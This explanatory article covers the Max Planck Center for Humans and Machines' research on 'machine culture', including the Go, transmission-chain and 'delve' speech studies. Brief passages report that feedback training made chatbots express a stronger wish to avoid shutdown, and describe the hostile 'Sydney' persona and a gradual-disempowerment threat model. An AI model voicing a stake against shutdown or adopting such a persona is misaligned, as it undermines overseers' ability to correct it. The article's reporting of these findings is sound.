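# Machine culture: the Center for Humans and Machines on AI and cultural evolution

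## The 2023 argument that machines take part in cultural evolution

The Center for Humans and Machines (CHM) is a research center at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Its director is the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan. According to the institute's *Humans and Machines* page, the center studies how digital media and artificial intelligence (AI) disrupt the way people think, learn, work, cooperate and govern. "Machine culture" is the third of the center's guiding concepts. On its *Concept 3* page, the institute forecasts competition among "superminds", groups of people and AI systems that jointly build and refine cultural artefacts and institutions.

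*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that intelligent machines now affect every process by which culture evolves. It calls the result machine culture, meaning culture that machines mediate or generate. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper as a Perspective, a format for argument and synthesis, so it reports no new experiments. Its fifteen authors include Rahwan and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich.

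In this field, culture means information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others by social transmission. A cultural trait is one unit of culture, such as a word, a technique, a belief or a way of opening a board game. People pick up traits by social learning, which includes watching someone and studying what they have made. The alternative is to work something out alone by trial and error. The center's concept page defines culture as information that individuals acquire "from other members of their species", which would exclude anything they learned from a chatbot. The Perspective's glossary uses the phrase "other individuals", and its argument depends on counting a machine as an individual.

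Cultural evolution is the change in this information over time. It needs variation (different traits exist in a population), transmission (traits pass from one individual to another) and selection (some traits become more common because more people adopt them). Traits can also spread or vanish by chance, which is called drift. Brinkmann and colleagues illustrate the three processes with examples from Europe between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder, a Chinese technology, added a new trait and changed how armies fought. Gutenberg's printing press changed transmission. The Renaissance taste for Classical ideals changed selection by altering which ideas and styles people preferred. Such changes have the greatest effect when they happen together, and Brinkmann and colleagues expect AI to change all three processes at once.

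A table titled "Tentative conjectures" summarises the argument, pairing fourteen machine capabilities with possible effects on culture. A few entries rest on observations, chiefly from the board game Go and from social media, but most describe what might happen.

### Variation

Programs that use reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) can start without any human examples, and Brinkmann and colleagues conjecture that they will find solutions "culturally alien" to humans. Thomas Edison tried more than 6,000 materials for his light bulb filament, while AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. No person can gather that much experience, so people rely on solutions from earlier generations, which keeps their own search close to those solutions. Brinkmann and colleagues also expect large neural networks to capture relations too complex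 for any theory that people could devise, and give the protein-structure program AlphaFold as an example.

Image generators and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by contrast learn from what people have already made and add variation by recombining it. The paper's main example is an avocado-shaped armchair that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E drew on request. Recombination could matter much more elsewhere, because a model that has processed hundreds of billions of words, from communities that never read one another, can join ideas that no single person holds together. In 2023 the authors left open whether such a model could produce anything relevant beyond the bounds of human culture, since its concepts came from people. However, they cited image generators built to avoid every established artistic style, whose pictures human judges rated as more creative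 than prestigious contemporary works.

In the table's last entry under variation, creative machines either help people take part in creative work or crowd them out. Both outcomes have precedents. Digital cameras let more people take good photographs, while farming left fewer people hunting. Because the entry allows either outcome, no observation could count against it, so it is better read as a question than as a prediction.

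### Transmission

People mishear, forget and misunderstand, so they risk losing part of what they know whenever they pass it on, and over time a population can lose a whole practice. Writing slowed such losses. Brinkmann and colleagues expect chatbots to help people pass on knowledge more accurately, because a chatbot stores knowledge like a book and answers questions like a teacher. They call chatbots cultural models, using "model" as anthropologists do, to mean someone whom others copy. Their conjecture covers only documented knowledge. LLMs reproduce poorly the languages and communities for which little text exists, so routine machine editing could erode the cultures that most need preserving.

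Another conjecture concerns compression. There are usually too many raw observations for a person to learn, so people pass on short rules instead, such as scientific theories. Machines can take in far more data, so where only prediction matters, people might pass on the data and let a machine regenerate the rule when they need it. Biologists, for example, might collect more protein structures to improve the next model and spend less effort refining theories of how atoms interact. The authors add that people may still want theories in order to understand anything.

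Researchers could test the part of the transmission argument about bias soonest. LLMs learn biases from their training text, such as the assumption that nurses are women, and biases tend to strengthen as people repeatedly pass material on. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield looked for human-like biases in ChatGPT. (Alberto Acerbi is also an author of the Perspective.) In a transmission chain, as in the children's game of telephone, each participant learns from an earlier one, and the experimenter tracks what survives. Here ChatGPT filled every place in the chain. The researchers asked the version of 9 January 2023 to shorten a story and allowed it to omit information. They then fed the summary back with the same request, for three steps in all, and ran five chains for each experiment. The material came from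 five earlier studies in which people had kept some kinds of content better than others.

| Content that competed | Example of the favoured kind | Advantage in proportion retained |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes, against details that do not | A wife cooks for her husband's boss | 0.058 |
| Negative events, against positive ones | A plane seat beside a man with a bad cold | 0.117 |
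| Social information, against non-social | A student's affair with a professor | 0.321 |
| Threats, against other product information | A shoe strap that can sprain an ankle | 0.523 |
| Negative, social or biologically impossible content, against the rest | Hairs of a chin turn into spiders | 0.076 |

An advantage of 0.1 means that ChatGPT kept ten percentage points more of the favoured kind. All five results are in the same direction as the human ones, but their sizes vary greatly. The advantage for stereotypes is six percentage points, much smaller than the advantage for threats. ChatGPT also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively. One story has a man "take an old woman's bag", which could mean helping her or stealing from her.

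The differences between ChatGPT and people are at least as informative as the similarities. In the original stereotype study, people at first retained more of the details that broke the stereotype, and favoured conforming details only later in the chain. ChatGPT favoured conforming details from the first step. It also favoured gossip over other social information, while people had shown no preference. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that human bias can come from attention, memory or the wish to communicate, while the model's can come only from its training text.

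The study only partly tests the Perspective's claim. It shows that one early chatbot, under one prompt, passed on stories with a human-like slant. But most of the change came at the first step, which gives little support to the idea that the slant grows with repetition. And no person read the summaries, so the experiments did not test whether a machine's slant changes what people believe or repeat.

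### Selection

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that selection happens at three levels. At one level, machines select what humans learn and from whom. People have always used shortcuts to make these choices, such as copying whatever is popular or whoever is successful, and ranking and recommendation software often automates the same shortcuts.

At another level, humans select how machines behave. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. "Machine culture" compares the model to a student who offers many solutions and the human raters to teachers who pick the best. But raters can choose badly. Earlier work had found that this training could lead chatbots to express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid shutdown, and "Machine culture" warns that raters who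 enjoy a good story may favor machines that spread "highly believable myths". Customers also select machines when they choose a model for its price or convenience. The machine itself thus becomes a cultural trait that people compare, copy, modify and abandon.

The remaining level is competition between humans and machines for the same work. Machines are faster and cheaper at many cognitive tasks, but running remained a sport after cars were invented. People may also value a human source for its own sake. Readers can find machine-written messages more empathic than human ones, but this may change once they learn who wrote them, perhaps because empathy takes effort from a person and that effort is part of the message. The authors expect specialisation more often than outright replacement.

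### Two opposite dangers

If a few companies' models came to dominate, culture could become more uniform. Brinkmann and colleagues connect this to model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on machine-generated data narrow their outputs to a few types. Each model slightly over-produces what was common in its training data, the next model learns from that output and over-produces it further, and rare material disappears. Fresh human material may prevent this, and the authors think machines might also find ways to preserve diversity without it. They called the evidence preliminary in 2023.

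The authors call the opposite danger a "Tower of Babel", after the biblical story in which God scatters the builders and confuses their languages. If each person's AI adapts to that person's opinions and confirms them, people may lose a shared picture of the world. The paper offers an analogy for this scenario but no measurements. Both dangers could also occur together, if millions of personal assistants built on one model confirmed their owners' differing opinions in the same prose. The authors ask researchers to measure how uniform a set of models is and to work out a healthy level of diversity, which the paper does not specify.

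Their boldest proposal takes up one paragraph. Companies, universities, cities and states already compete, and the more successful forms spread. Selection could "in principle" work the same way on organisations that combine people with AI, eventually including AI far more capable than any human. People might secure their survival and agency by engineering that process. The center's concept page states, without this caution, that evolution among superminds will determine the future. Neither text explains why organisations that keep people in charge would outcompete the others.

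### Is the Darwinian analogy too loose?

Natural selection depends on genes being copied very accurately. Researchers have long disagreed about whether culture has anything comparable, and Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, explain the disagreement with two examples. Parents naming a baby usually copy an existing name exactly, so selection determines which names spread. People retelling Cinderella reconstruct the story instead of repeating it word for word, and the pumpkin coach survives because it is easy to remember and reinvent. Some anthropologists call such stable points cultural attractors. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, therefore warn against treating the persistence of a tradition as proof that people copied it faithfully.

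Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, takes the argument further. He imagines a photocopier that darkens every copy. Someone who keeps feeding the copies back in ends up with a black sheet, which the machine then reproduces perfectly, and a visitor arriving then would conclude that it works. His historical example is the copying of manuscripts by hand. Scribes tried to restore the original wording and sometimes succeeded, but many of their errors came from these attempts. The same process both preserved and changed the wording, so a theory that gives variation and transmission separate causes misses how the texts evolved.

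Morin's description fits chatbots well, though he wrote years before them. In the negativity experiment, ChatGPT passed on the plot, dropped pleasant details and made ambiguous ones more negative, all in a single summary. Dividing that process into variation, transmission and selection is partly a choice of labels.

Acerbi and Mesoudi treat faithful copying and reconstruction as ends of a continuum, and say the balance between them is an empirical matter that varies by domain and by how finely one divides culture into units. Morin agrees that the balance needs estimating case by case. Brinkmann and colleagues say that the three properties need not come from distinct processes, and claim only that they make a useful framework. Usefulness is the right standard because, as *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out, one can always define "Darwinian" broadly enough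 to fit culture. The framework is more useful for clearly bounded traits, such as a Go move or a word, whose copies researchers can count, than for advice or a worldview.

### Participants or technologies?

Another objection accepts that AI will change culture but denies that it takes part in cultural evolution. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one usable number and loses most of the detail. A large model does something similar to the text and images that people have produced. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Agents, by contrast, perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and form new goals. Farrell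 and colleagues see none of these abilities in large models and do not expect greater scale to produce them. One of them, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), writes that a cultural technology modifies the process of transmission and that LLMs are a new form of information retrieval.

If they are right, less belongs in the column on variation, because the novelty comes from people. Attention then moves to ownership and to who profits when a model condenses everybody's writing. Institutions such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks came to restrain earlier technologies because people fought for them.

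Beheim (2025) gives a counterexample in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. The 2016 version of AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, may be a summary of what humans knew, but later Go programs learned without human games and so cannot be. This counts against a claim about AI in general, but Farrell and colleagues limited theirs to large models trained on human data and explicitly set aside more agent-like systems. However, the boundary between these kinds of system has shifted. Brinkmann and colleagues already noted in 2023 that reinforcement learning was improving generative AI, and by October 2026 Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, could describe agents built on generative models as part of the public face of AI.

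A more basic reply is that taking part in cultural evolution, as the Perspective defines it, requires no beliefs or goals. A machine takes part if it produces traits that others adopt, or alters or filters what passes between them. By that definition, one system can be both a technology and a participant, and James Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 objection, now seems to accept this. Guilbeault and colleagues cite both papers in support of a single position, and call the same model an instrument for reading culture and "a new actor rewriting it". *AI as Social Technology* (2026) still calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, but the Perspective's argument does not require them to be self-motivated.

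### The darker conclusion, and the 2026 restatement

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from a similar evolutionary picture and cite the Perspective on AI's growing part in it. They examine how humanity might gradually lose control of its institutions without a sudden AI takeover. They argue that culture has stayed roughly compatible with human welfare because it needed human hosts. Useful practices helped the communities that held them, and the damage from ruinous ones was limited because a community that destroyed itself took its ideas with it. Even with earlier technologies such as print, culture still needed people to spread. AI could in time replace human cognition in every role, which would remove the limit on damage. Selection might then favour whatever AI systems can easily process and pass on, too quickly for people to build up resistance.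 *Memetic Capture* (2026) adds a further step, in which people can no longer recognise that the displacement has happened.

The extra premise is that human hosts become dispensable, and the evidence for it is thin. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, the reports entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. This is a real feedback loop between machine output and machine training, but humans still did the selecting. Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, and companies now usually adjust their models to suppress it.

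Kulveit and colleagues challenge the Perspective's hope for selection among organisations. They expect institutions that resist automation to lose to those that do not, because keeping humans in the loop is slow and costly. Both views rely on competition but lead to opposite results. The outcome depends on what competition rewards, and the Perspective's use of the word "engineering" implies that unguided competition may not reward human agency.

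Rahwan returned to the subject as a co-author of Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026). *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* makes machine culture one of six research directions and uses firmer language, calling AI "an active participant" that influences which information people see emphasised and which they see pushed aside. The section presents no new data to justify the firmer language, but it proposes ways to collect some. Han and colleagues suggest simulating how traits spread through a network when recommendation software pursues different objectives, running live comparisons on platforms between engagement and diversity, and analysing human feedback in training as a form of cultural selection on AI. They still list model collapse among the outcomes to avoid. Meanwhile, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) study the conjecture about alien solutions in the laboratory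 in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. They attach three conditions to it: a machine's strategy must be non-trivial, learnable and clearly better than what people already do.

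## Experiments on whether people keep strategies discovered by machines

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to enclose more of the board. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The program estimated that a human would play its most famous move of the match once in 10,000 times. The center's experiments grew out of what human professionals did afterwards.

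In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a later superhuman program, to compare the chances of winning after each move with the chances after the program's own choice. By this measure, the quality of human play was nearly flat for 66 years, then rose substantially after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first move that made a game differ from all earlier recorded games was on average 0.61 points worse on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, it was about 0.09 points worse.

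Two findings suggest that professionals did more than memorise the machine's moves. About 40 percent of the human moves matched the program's choice, but the improvement remained when Shin and colleagues excluded them. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position not found in any earlier recorded game.

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment with a comparison group. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

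Beheim studied the first two moves of 118,348 Go games between humans, played from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, whereas many had appeared in the early twentieth century. Programs that taught themselves without human games converged on openings that people already favoured. Beheim suggests that AlphaGo's style would have been revolutionary to players in 1916 but not necessarily to players in 2016. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding on the quality of play, because they studied the first 60 moves of each game, and players can improve a great deal within a familiar opening. But it makes Go a weaker example of people adopting wholly unfamiliar ideas.

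### The 2022 experiment: a gain that faded

Historical records cannot show what the same players would have done without the machine. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) therefore built transmission chains of eight players and put an algorithm in the second position in half of the chains.

Participants had to find a profitable route through a network of six nodes, with two possible moves from each node. Every move was worth −100, −20, 20 or 140 points. Participants could see the whole network. They first watched an animation of the previous player's eight moves on the same network, along with the score, and then had 15 seconds to enter eight moves of their own. Nobody told them whether the previous player was human. The 177 participants played up to 80 rounds each, always on a new network, which filled 1,600 chains.

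The researchers gave the algorithm a bias opposite to a human one. When people plan several moves ahead, they tend to stop exploring a route once it includes a large loss. A simple model captures this:

value of a move = its immediate reward + *w* × value of the best continuation

Here *w* is the weight a player gives to what comes later. In a pilot study, people's choices fitted a weight of 0.80 after ordinary moves but 0.55 after a loss of 100 points. The algorithm used 0.50 after ordinary moves and 0.95 after a large loss.

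In an invented example, a person chooses between two moves. The first loses 100 points and leads to 200 more, for a true total of 100. The second earns 20 and leads to 60 more, for a total of 80. With the human weights, the first move is valued at −100 + 0.55 × 200 = 10 and the second at 20 + 0.80 × 60 = 68, so a person would usually pick the second and end up with 20 fewer points. With the algorithm's weights, the values are 90 and 50, so it would favour the first move. The human habit works better on other networks, which made up half of those in the experiment. The researchers also tuned the algorithm to score about as well as a person overall, so they were testing the effect of a different bias, not of superhuman skill.

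On the networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the player directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than a counterpart in a human-only chain. The next player's estimated gain was 13 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gain had disappeared from the fifth position onwards.

Part of the explanation is that learners copied about 17 percent fewer moves from the algorithm's solutions than from human solutions with equal scores. They did not know which solutions were the algorithm's, so distrust of machines cannot have been the reason. The moves themselves put them off, and people in the human-only chains also copied less from solutions that contained more large losses.

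An earlier experiment without machines, reported in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation* (Thompson and Griffiths, 2021), found a similar pull towards the familiar. People in chains each tried to improve a virtual arrowhead inherited from the previous participant. The researchers varied which shape scored best. The designs settled roughly a third of the way from the shape people found natural to the best one. Feedback on scores helped, but each new participant also pulled the design back towards the shape that felt natural.

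### The 2026 experiment: eight players in each generation

In the larger experiment, published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the single chain with small populations. They recruited 1,155 people online and formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other fifteen, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all later players were human.

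Each new network had 12 nodes, and a player made ten moves. A move was worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. This time players saw only the moves available from their current node. The 400-point moves were in a part of the network that players could reach from the lowest level only by taking at least three losses, while 200-point moves were available without any loss.

An illustrative path using these reward levels shows how avoiding early losses can lower the final score. A short-sighted player gains 200 points on each of ten moves and finishes with 2,000. Another player loses 50 points on each of the first three moves, then gains 400 on each of the remaining seven, and finishes with 2,650. This second player is 750 points behind after three moves and takes the lead only on the seventh, with 1,450 points to 1,400. A player who turns back after one loss never discovers the larger rewards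 that follow.

The machine players used deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network estimates how many points each move will eventually bring. The estimate is the immediate reward plus 0.99 times the value of the best next move. Later rewards therefore lose little weight, and 400 points three moves away still count as about 388, far more than the losses on the way. Like the human players, the machines saw only the next available moves. But they practised on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while a person in the first generation completed six networks. In training, the machines too found the short-sighted strategy first and later abandoned it.

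From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation and chose one as a demonstrator. The participant watched that player's solution to a network, repeated it move by move, then attempted the same network alone and received feedback. After four such rounds, the participant solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from those solutions. Because no participant met the same network twice, memorising a path didn't help, and people had to learn the principle behind it.

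Among the 600 participants in the human-only populations, one person discovered the optimal strategy, and four others learned it as a result. In every mixed population, at least one person learned it from the machines. Nine of these fifteen populations kept it in every later generation, and the other six lost it at some point.

In the generation that could copy machines directly, 90 percent of learners chose one, although nobody had labelled the players as human or machine. By the last generation, every participant in the mixed populations could be traced back to a machine through a chain of earlier learners. This was also true in the six populations that had lost the strategy, so such a link does not show that the strategy was passed on.

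In the generation directly after the machines, participants in the mixed populations earned about 405 points more per network than those in human-only populations. Three generations later, the advantage had fallen to about 229 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 72 to 407. The researchers counted a population as having kept the strategy if its best players used it, even if other players did not.

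Participants described their approach in written notes that later players never saw. In the mixed populations, between 30 and 50 percent of each generation after the first mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Almost nobody in the human-only populations did, except in the one that had discovered the strategy, where half of the final generation described it. People treated the strategy in much the same way whether a machine or another person had found it.

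### Why choosing whom to copy matters

A separate experiment isolates one of the changes between 2022 and 2026. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) asked 3,450 people to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time. Participants earned more for using fewer comparisons. After a first generation that worked alone, participants in only half of the populations could see how well earlier players had done before choosing whom to learn from.

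Two sorting methods became common. Selection sort is a fixed list of 15 comparisons that is easy to describe and remember. Gnome sort chooses each comparison based on the last result and sometimes needs only five, but it is much harder to teach. Gnome sort came to dominate eight of ten populations in which people could see how well others performed, while selection sort dominated nine of ten in which they could not. Most people who watched an excellent player still failed to become one, but so many learners chose excellent players that enough succeeded for gnome sort to spread.

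Participants in the center's 2022 experiment could not copy selectively in this way. Each saw the score of the one player they could learn from, but had nothing to compare it with. The two designs also differ in other ways.

| | 2022 chains | 2026 populations |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a learner could copy | The one previous player | Any of five players from the previous generation |
| Scores shown | The previous player's | All five players' averages, and the learner's own |
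| Machine players | One, in second position | Three of eight, in the first generation |
| Skill of the machine | About human level overall | Well above human level |
| Practice with a demonstrator | One viewing, then 15 seconds to respond | Four networks, with repetition and feedback |
| Did accepting losses pay? | On some networks | On all of them, as a general strategy |

Any of these changes could have helped. The last may matter a great deal, because participants in 2026 could learn one rule and use it on every network, while those in 2022 had to judge each network afresh. A strategy could also disappear in 2022 as soon as one person ignored it, whereas in 2026 several people usually held it at once. No experiment with machine players has changed these features one at a time, so the evidence that choice was decisive comes from the sorting study and from simulations.

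In the 2025 preprint of the larger study, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues simulated five generations of eight agents, making the machines 1,000 times more likely than the human agents to discover the best strategy. When agents copied the highest scorer they could see, the machines' discovery spread and lasted, even if humans would almost never have made it. When agents copied somebody at random, adding machines did not have this effect.

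Unlike random copying, choosing the best player to copy compensates in every generation for failed attempts to learn the strategy. Suppose that copying succeeds nine times out of ten and that no human agent finds the strategy alone. Three machines among eight players give it a starting share of 37.5 percent. If agents copy a random player, an average of 37.5 percent of them meet the strategy and a tenth of those fail to learn it, so its expected share falls to 34 percent in the next generation and 25 percent in the last. If they instead copy the best of five randomly drawn players, 55 of the 56 possible draws include at least one machine. About 88 percent of agents therefore learn the strategy in the next generation, and its share then stays near 90 percent.

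The published paper has a different simulation, with 20 generations of 20 agents and five machines at the start. Each human agent makes ten attempts, and only one attempt in a hundred is at the unfamiliar strategy, so ten human agents together try it about once. A machine with 1,000 attempts and no preference tries it about 500 times. More attempts and the lack of bias each made lasting adoption more likely. Adoption fell when the strategy was hard to pass on, when agents paid less attention to differences in performance, or when scores were noisy.

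These results fit the three conditions that Brinkmann and colleagues set for a lasting machine influence. The strategy must be hard for people to find themselves, or the machine adds nothing. People must be able to learn it and pass it on, or it disappears. Its advantage must also be visible, or learners do not know whom to copy. The human experiment did not vary these conditions. The researchers used pilot studies to find a task that met them, after rejecting some strategies that people discovered unaided and others that were too long and exact for anyone to learn. The experiment therefore shows that machine discoveries can last when all three conditions hold. The finding that they fail to last otherwise comes from the simulations, where it follows largely from the assumptions.

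### How far the result reaches

The 2026 task made learning unusually easy. Every candidate came with an accurate score, whereas a doctor or manager who wants to copy a successful colleague has to guess how much of the success was luck. The strategy was also easy to state: take the small losses first to reach the big rewards. A typical participant finished the whole study in about 14 minutes and had no professional pride or established practice at stake.

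Population size also matters. If one person in 600 discovers the strategy, a group of eight will rarely include a discoverer, but a town of 60,000 would have about a hundred, and people would copy them for the same reason they copied the machines. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's advantage in discovery may be greatest in small groups. For a large society, the interesting strategies are those that nobody finds for decades, and these may also be harder to learn.

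Five generations are too few to show that a strategy will last permanently. According to the 2022 paper, a chain with a limited set of solutions and some chance of loss at every step eventually retains no trace of how it began. Larger groups and selective copying slow this down, perhaps enormously, but six of fifteen populations lost the strategy within four generations. *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release for the study, describes the consequence as the beginning of an "age of machine culture", which is a broad claim to base on a points game.

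Outside games, AlphaFold shows that a discovery can be valuable and still fail the test. Its predictions are superhuman, but Brinkmann and colleagues judge that it has not, or not yet, given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. If the program disappeared, its stored predictions would remain, but nobody could take over its work. This is their interpretation, which they did not measure. People can sometimes learn from the knowledge inside a neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero for ideas that people did not have. Chess grandmasters could apply some of them after seeing a few examples.

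A mathematical proof should be easier to learn from than a set of predictions, because it lays out its reasoning in steps that people can follow. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture on the same day in November 2026. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the determinant, the number of additions and multiplications needed grows only moderately with the size of the table. The proofs show that for the permanent it grows faster than any fixed power of that size. Mathematicians can judge such a result by checking the argument, without having to interpret noisy scores. Aaronson wrote one day after the release, too early to tell whether people would use the ideas on other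 problems.

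## ChatGPT's preferred words in human speech

Words are among the easiest cultural traits to count, and ChatGPT's preference for certain words gave researchers a convenient set to track. After ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the words it tends to add when editing text, above all "delve", became far more common in scientific papers. But this may only show that scientists let ChatGPT edit their papers, since an author can accept "delve" in a draft without starting to use the word themselves.

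Speech is better evidence of learning than writing, because people rarely consult a chatbot while speaking. Hiromu Yakura, a postdoctoral researcher at the center, told Scientific American that about a year after ChatGPT came out he noticed he was using "delve" more, and wondered whether other people were too. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) began with about 280,000 talks from the YouTube channels of academic institutions. The July 2025 version covered 360,445 talks and added 771,591 conversational podcast episodes, for a total of 740,249 hours. The 2026 version has an experiment and a new, larger podcast collection that runs to April 2026.

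The podcasts matter because academics often read their talks aloud. When the researchers checked 50 talks containing "delve", the speaker showed signs of reading in 32 percent and none in 58 percent. Software checked that each podcast had at least two speakers who took turns. In 2026 the researchers added a second filter, trained on 399 episodes that three listeners had rated for filler words, repetitions and corrections. This filter left 824,634 episodes.

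### The GPT score

To find out which words ChatGPT favours, Yakura and colleagues collected texts that people had written before its release and had OpenAI's models polish them, improve them or rephrase them for clarity. For each word, they compared the share of originals that contained it with the share of edited versions that did. The GPT score is the difference in log-odds:

GPT score = ln[*p*(edited) / (1 − *p*(edited))] − ln[*p*(human) / (1 − *p*(human))]

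If a word appears in 0.1 percent of human texts and 10 percent of edited ones, its odds rise from about 0.001 to 0.111, a factor of 111. The word's score is the natural logarithm of that factor, about 4.7. A score of zero means that editing leaves the word as common as before, and a negative score means that editing makes it less common.

The main score uses scientific abstracts and three models from before May 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models and instructions people used, so the researchers took the median over 1,000 random mixes. "Delve" came first, with a score above 4. "Underscore", "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" all scored above 2.5, which means editing multiplied their odds by at least 12.

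These preferences changed during the years when people might have been picking them up. In abstracts edited by GPT-3.5-turbo, the odds of finding "delve" were about 380 times the human odds. The factor was 100 for GPT-4-turbo, 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 used the word less than people did.

### Estimating speech without ChatGPT

Word use changes for many reasons, so the researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. They based the estimate on a weighted mix of other words, a method called synthetic control.

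The researchers first discarded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because people who take up "delve" may drop its synonyms. They also discarded the half of the vocabulary that ChatGPT most strongly favored or avoided. From the rest they took the 100 words whose use had risen and fallen most like that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release, and weighted them so that their combined use matched that of "delve" over those years as closely as possible. In science and technology podcasts, "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars" carry 82 percent of the weight, though they are unrelated in meaning to "delve".

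The next step was to fit a line with a bend in it to the gap between the real word and its synthetic version:

gap = *a* + *b*₁ × time + *b*₂ × time since release

Time is in years, the gap is in base-10 logarithms, and the last term is zero before the release. The coefficient *b*₂ is the change in trend. A value of 0.1 means that the word's yearly growth factor became 26 percent higher than before, since 10^0.1 is about 1.26. A value of 0.18 means it became about 50 percent higher.

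A gap could also open by chance, so the researchers ran placebo tests. They treated each of the 100 comparison words in turn as if it were the one ChatGPT favoured, built a synthetic control for it, and compared the size of the gap after the release with the size before. If no placebo word matches "delve", the p-value is 1/101, or 0.010, the lowest possible in this test.

### A rise and then a fall

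"Delve" reached that lowest value in academic talks. The 2025 version reported extra growth of about 25 to 50 percent a year for many of the top words and no significant change for others. "Comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" rose significantly in the talks. In the 2024 analysis, "underscore" and "groundbreaking" did not rise significantly, although ChatGPT inserts both very often.

In the 2025 podcast data, "delve" rose significantly in science and technology, business and education, but not in religion or sports. The 2026 version, with its stricter filter, gives a slightly weaker picture. It also follows the word for nearly two more years. (It has no religion group, because few religious podcasts are conversations.)

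| Podcast group | "Delve" against its synthetic control, 13–18 months after release (95% interval) | The same, November 2025 to April 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| "All" | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

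Only the science and technology result is clearly above zero. Education now falls just short of significance, and the "All" group shows no clear rise. The results are therefore evidence about people who talk about technology for work or as a hobby, but not yet about English speakers in general.

"Delve" is an extreme case among ChatGPT's words. In science and technology podcasts, the 36 words in the top 1 percent of GPT scores had an average change in trend of 0.030, or about 7 percent a year. That average is more than twice the upper limit of what chance would produce, and it barely changes when "delve" is excluded. But only 13 of the 36 words showed a clear rise when considered individually.

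The fall is harder to interpret than the rise. Yakura and colleagues write that "delve" dropped below its old baseline after newspapers and social media had made it notorious. In science and technology podcasts, however, the interval for the latest months includes zero, so the data show little more than that the increase has gone. The clearest drop is in the "All" group, which had shown no clear increase. Perhaps people who never took up the word learned to avoid it, or perhaps a mix of words chosen for its fit up to 2022 is no longer a good guide in 2026.

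### Other explanations

The podcast filters deal fairly well with the suspicion that speakers were reading scripts written by ChatGPT. The spontaneity filter is only about 90 percent accurate, and a host may still read out an advertisement or a prepared question. But such passages would have to account for a large share of all uses of "delve" to produce a 44 percent rise.

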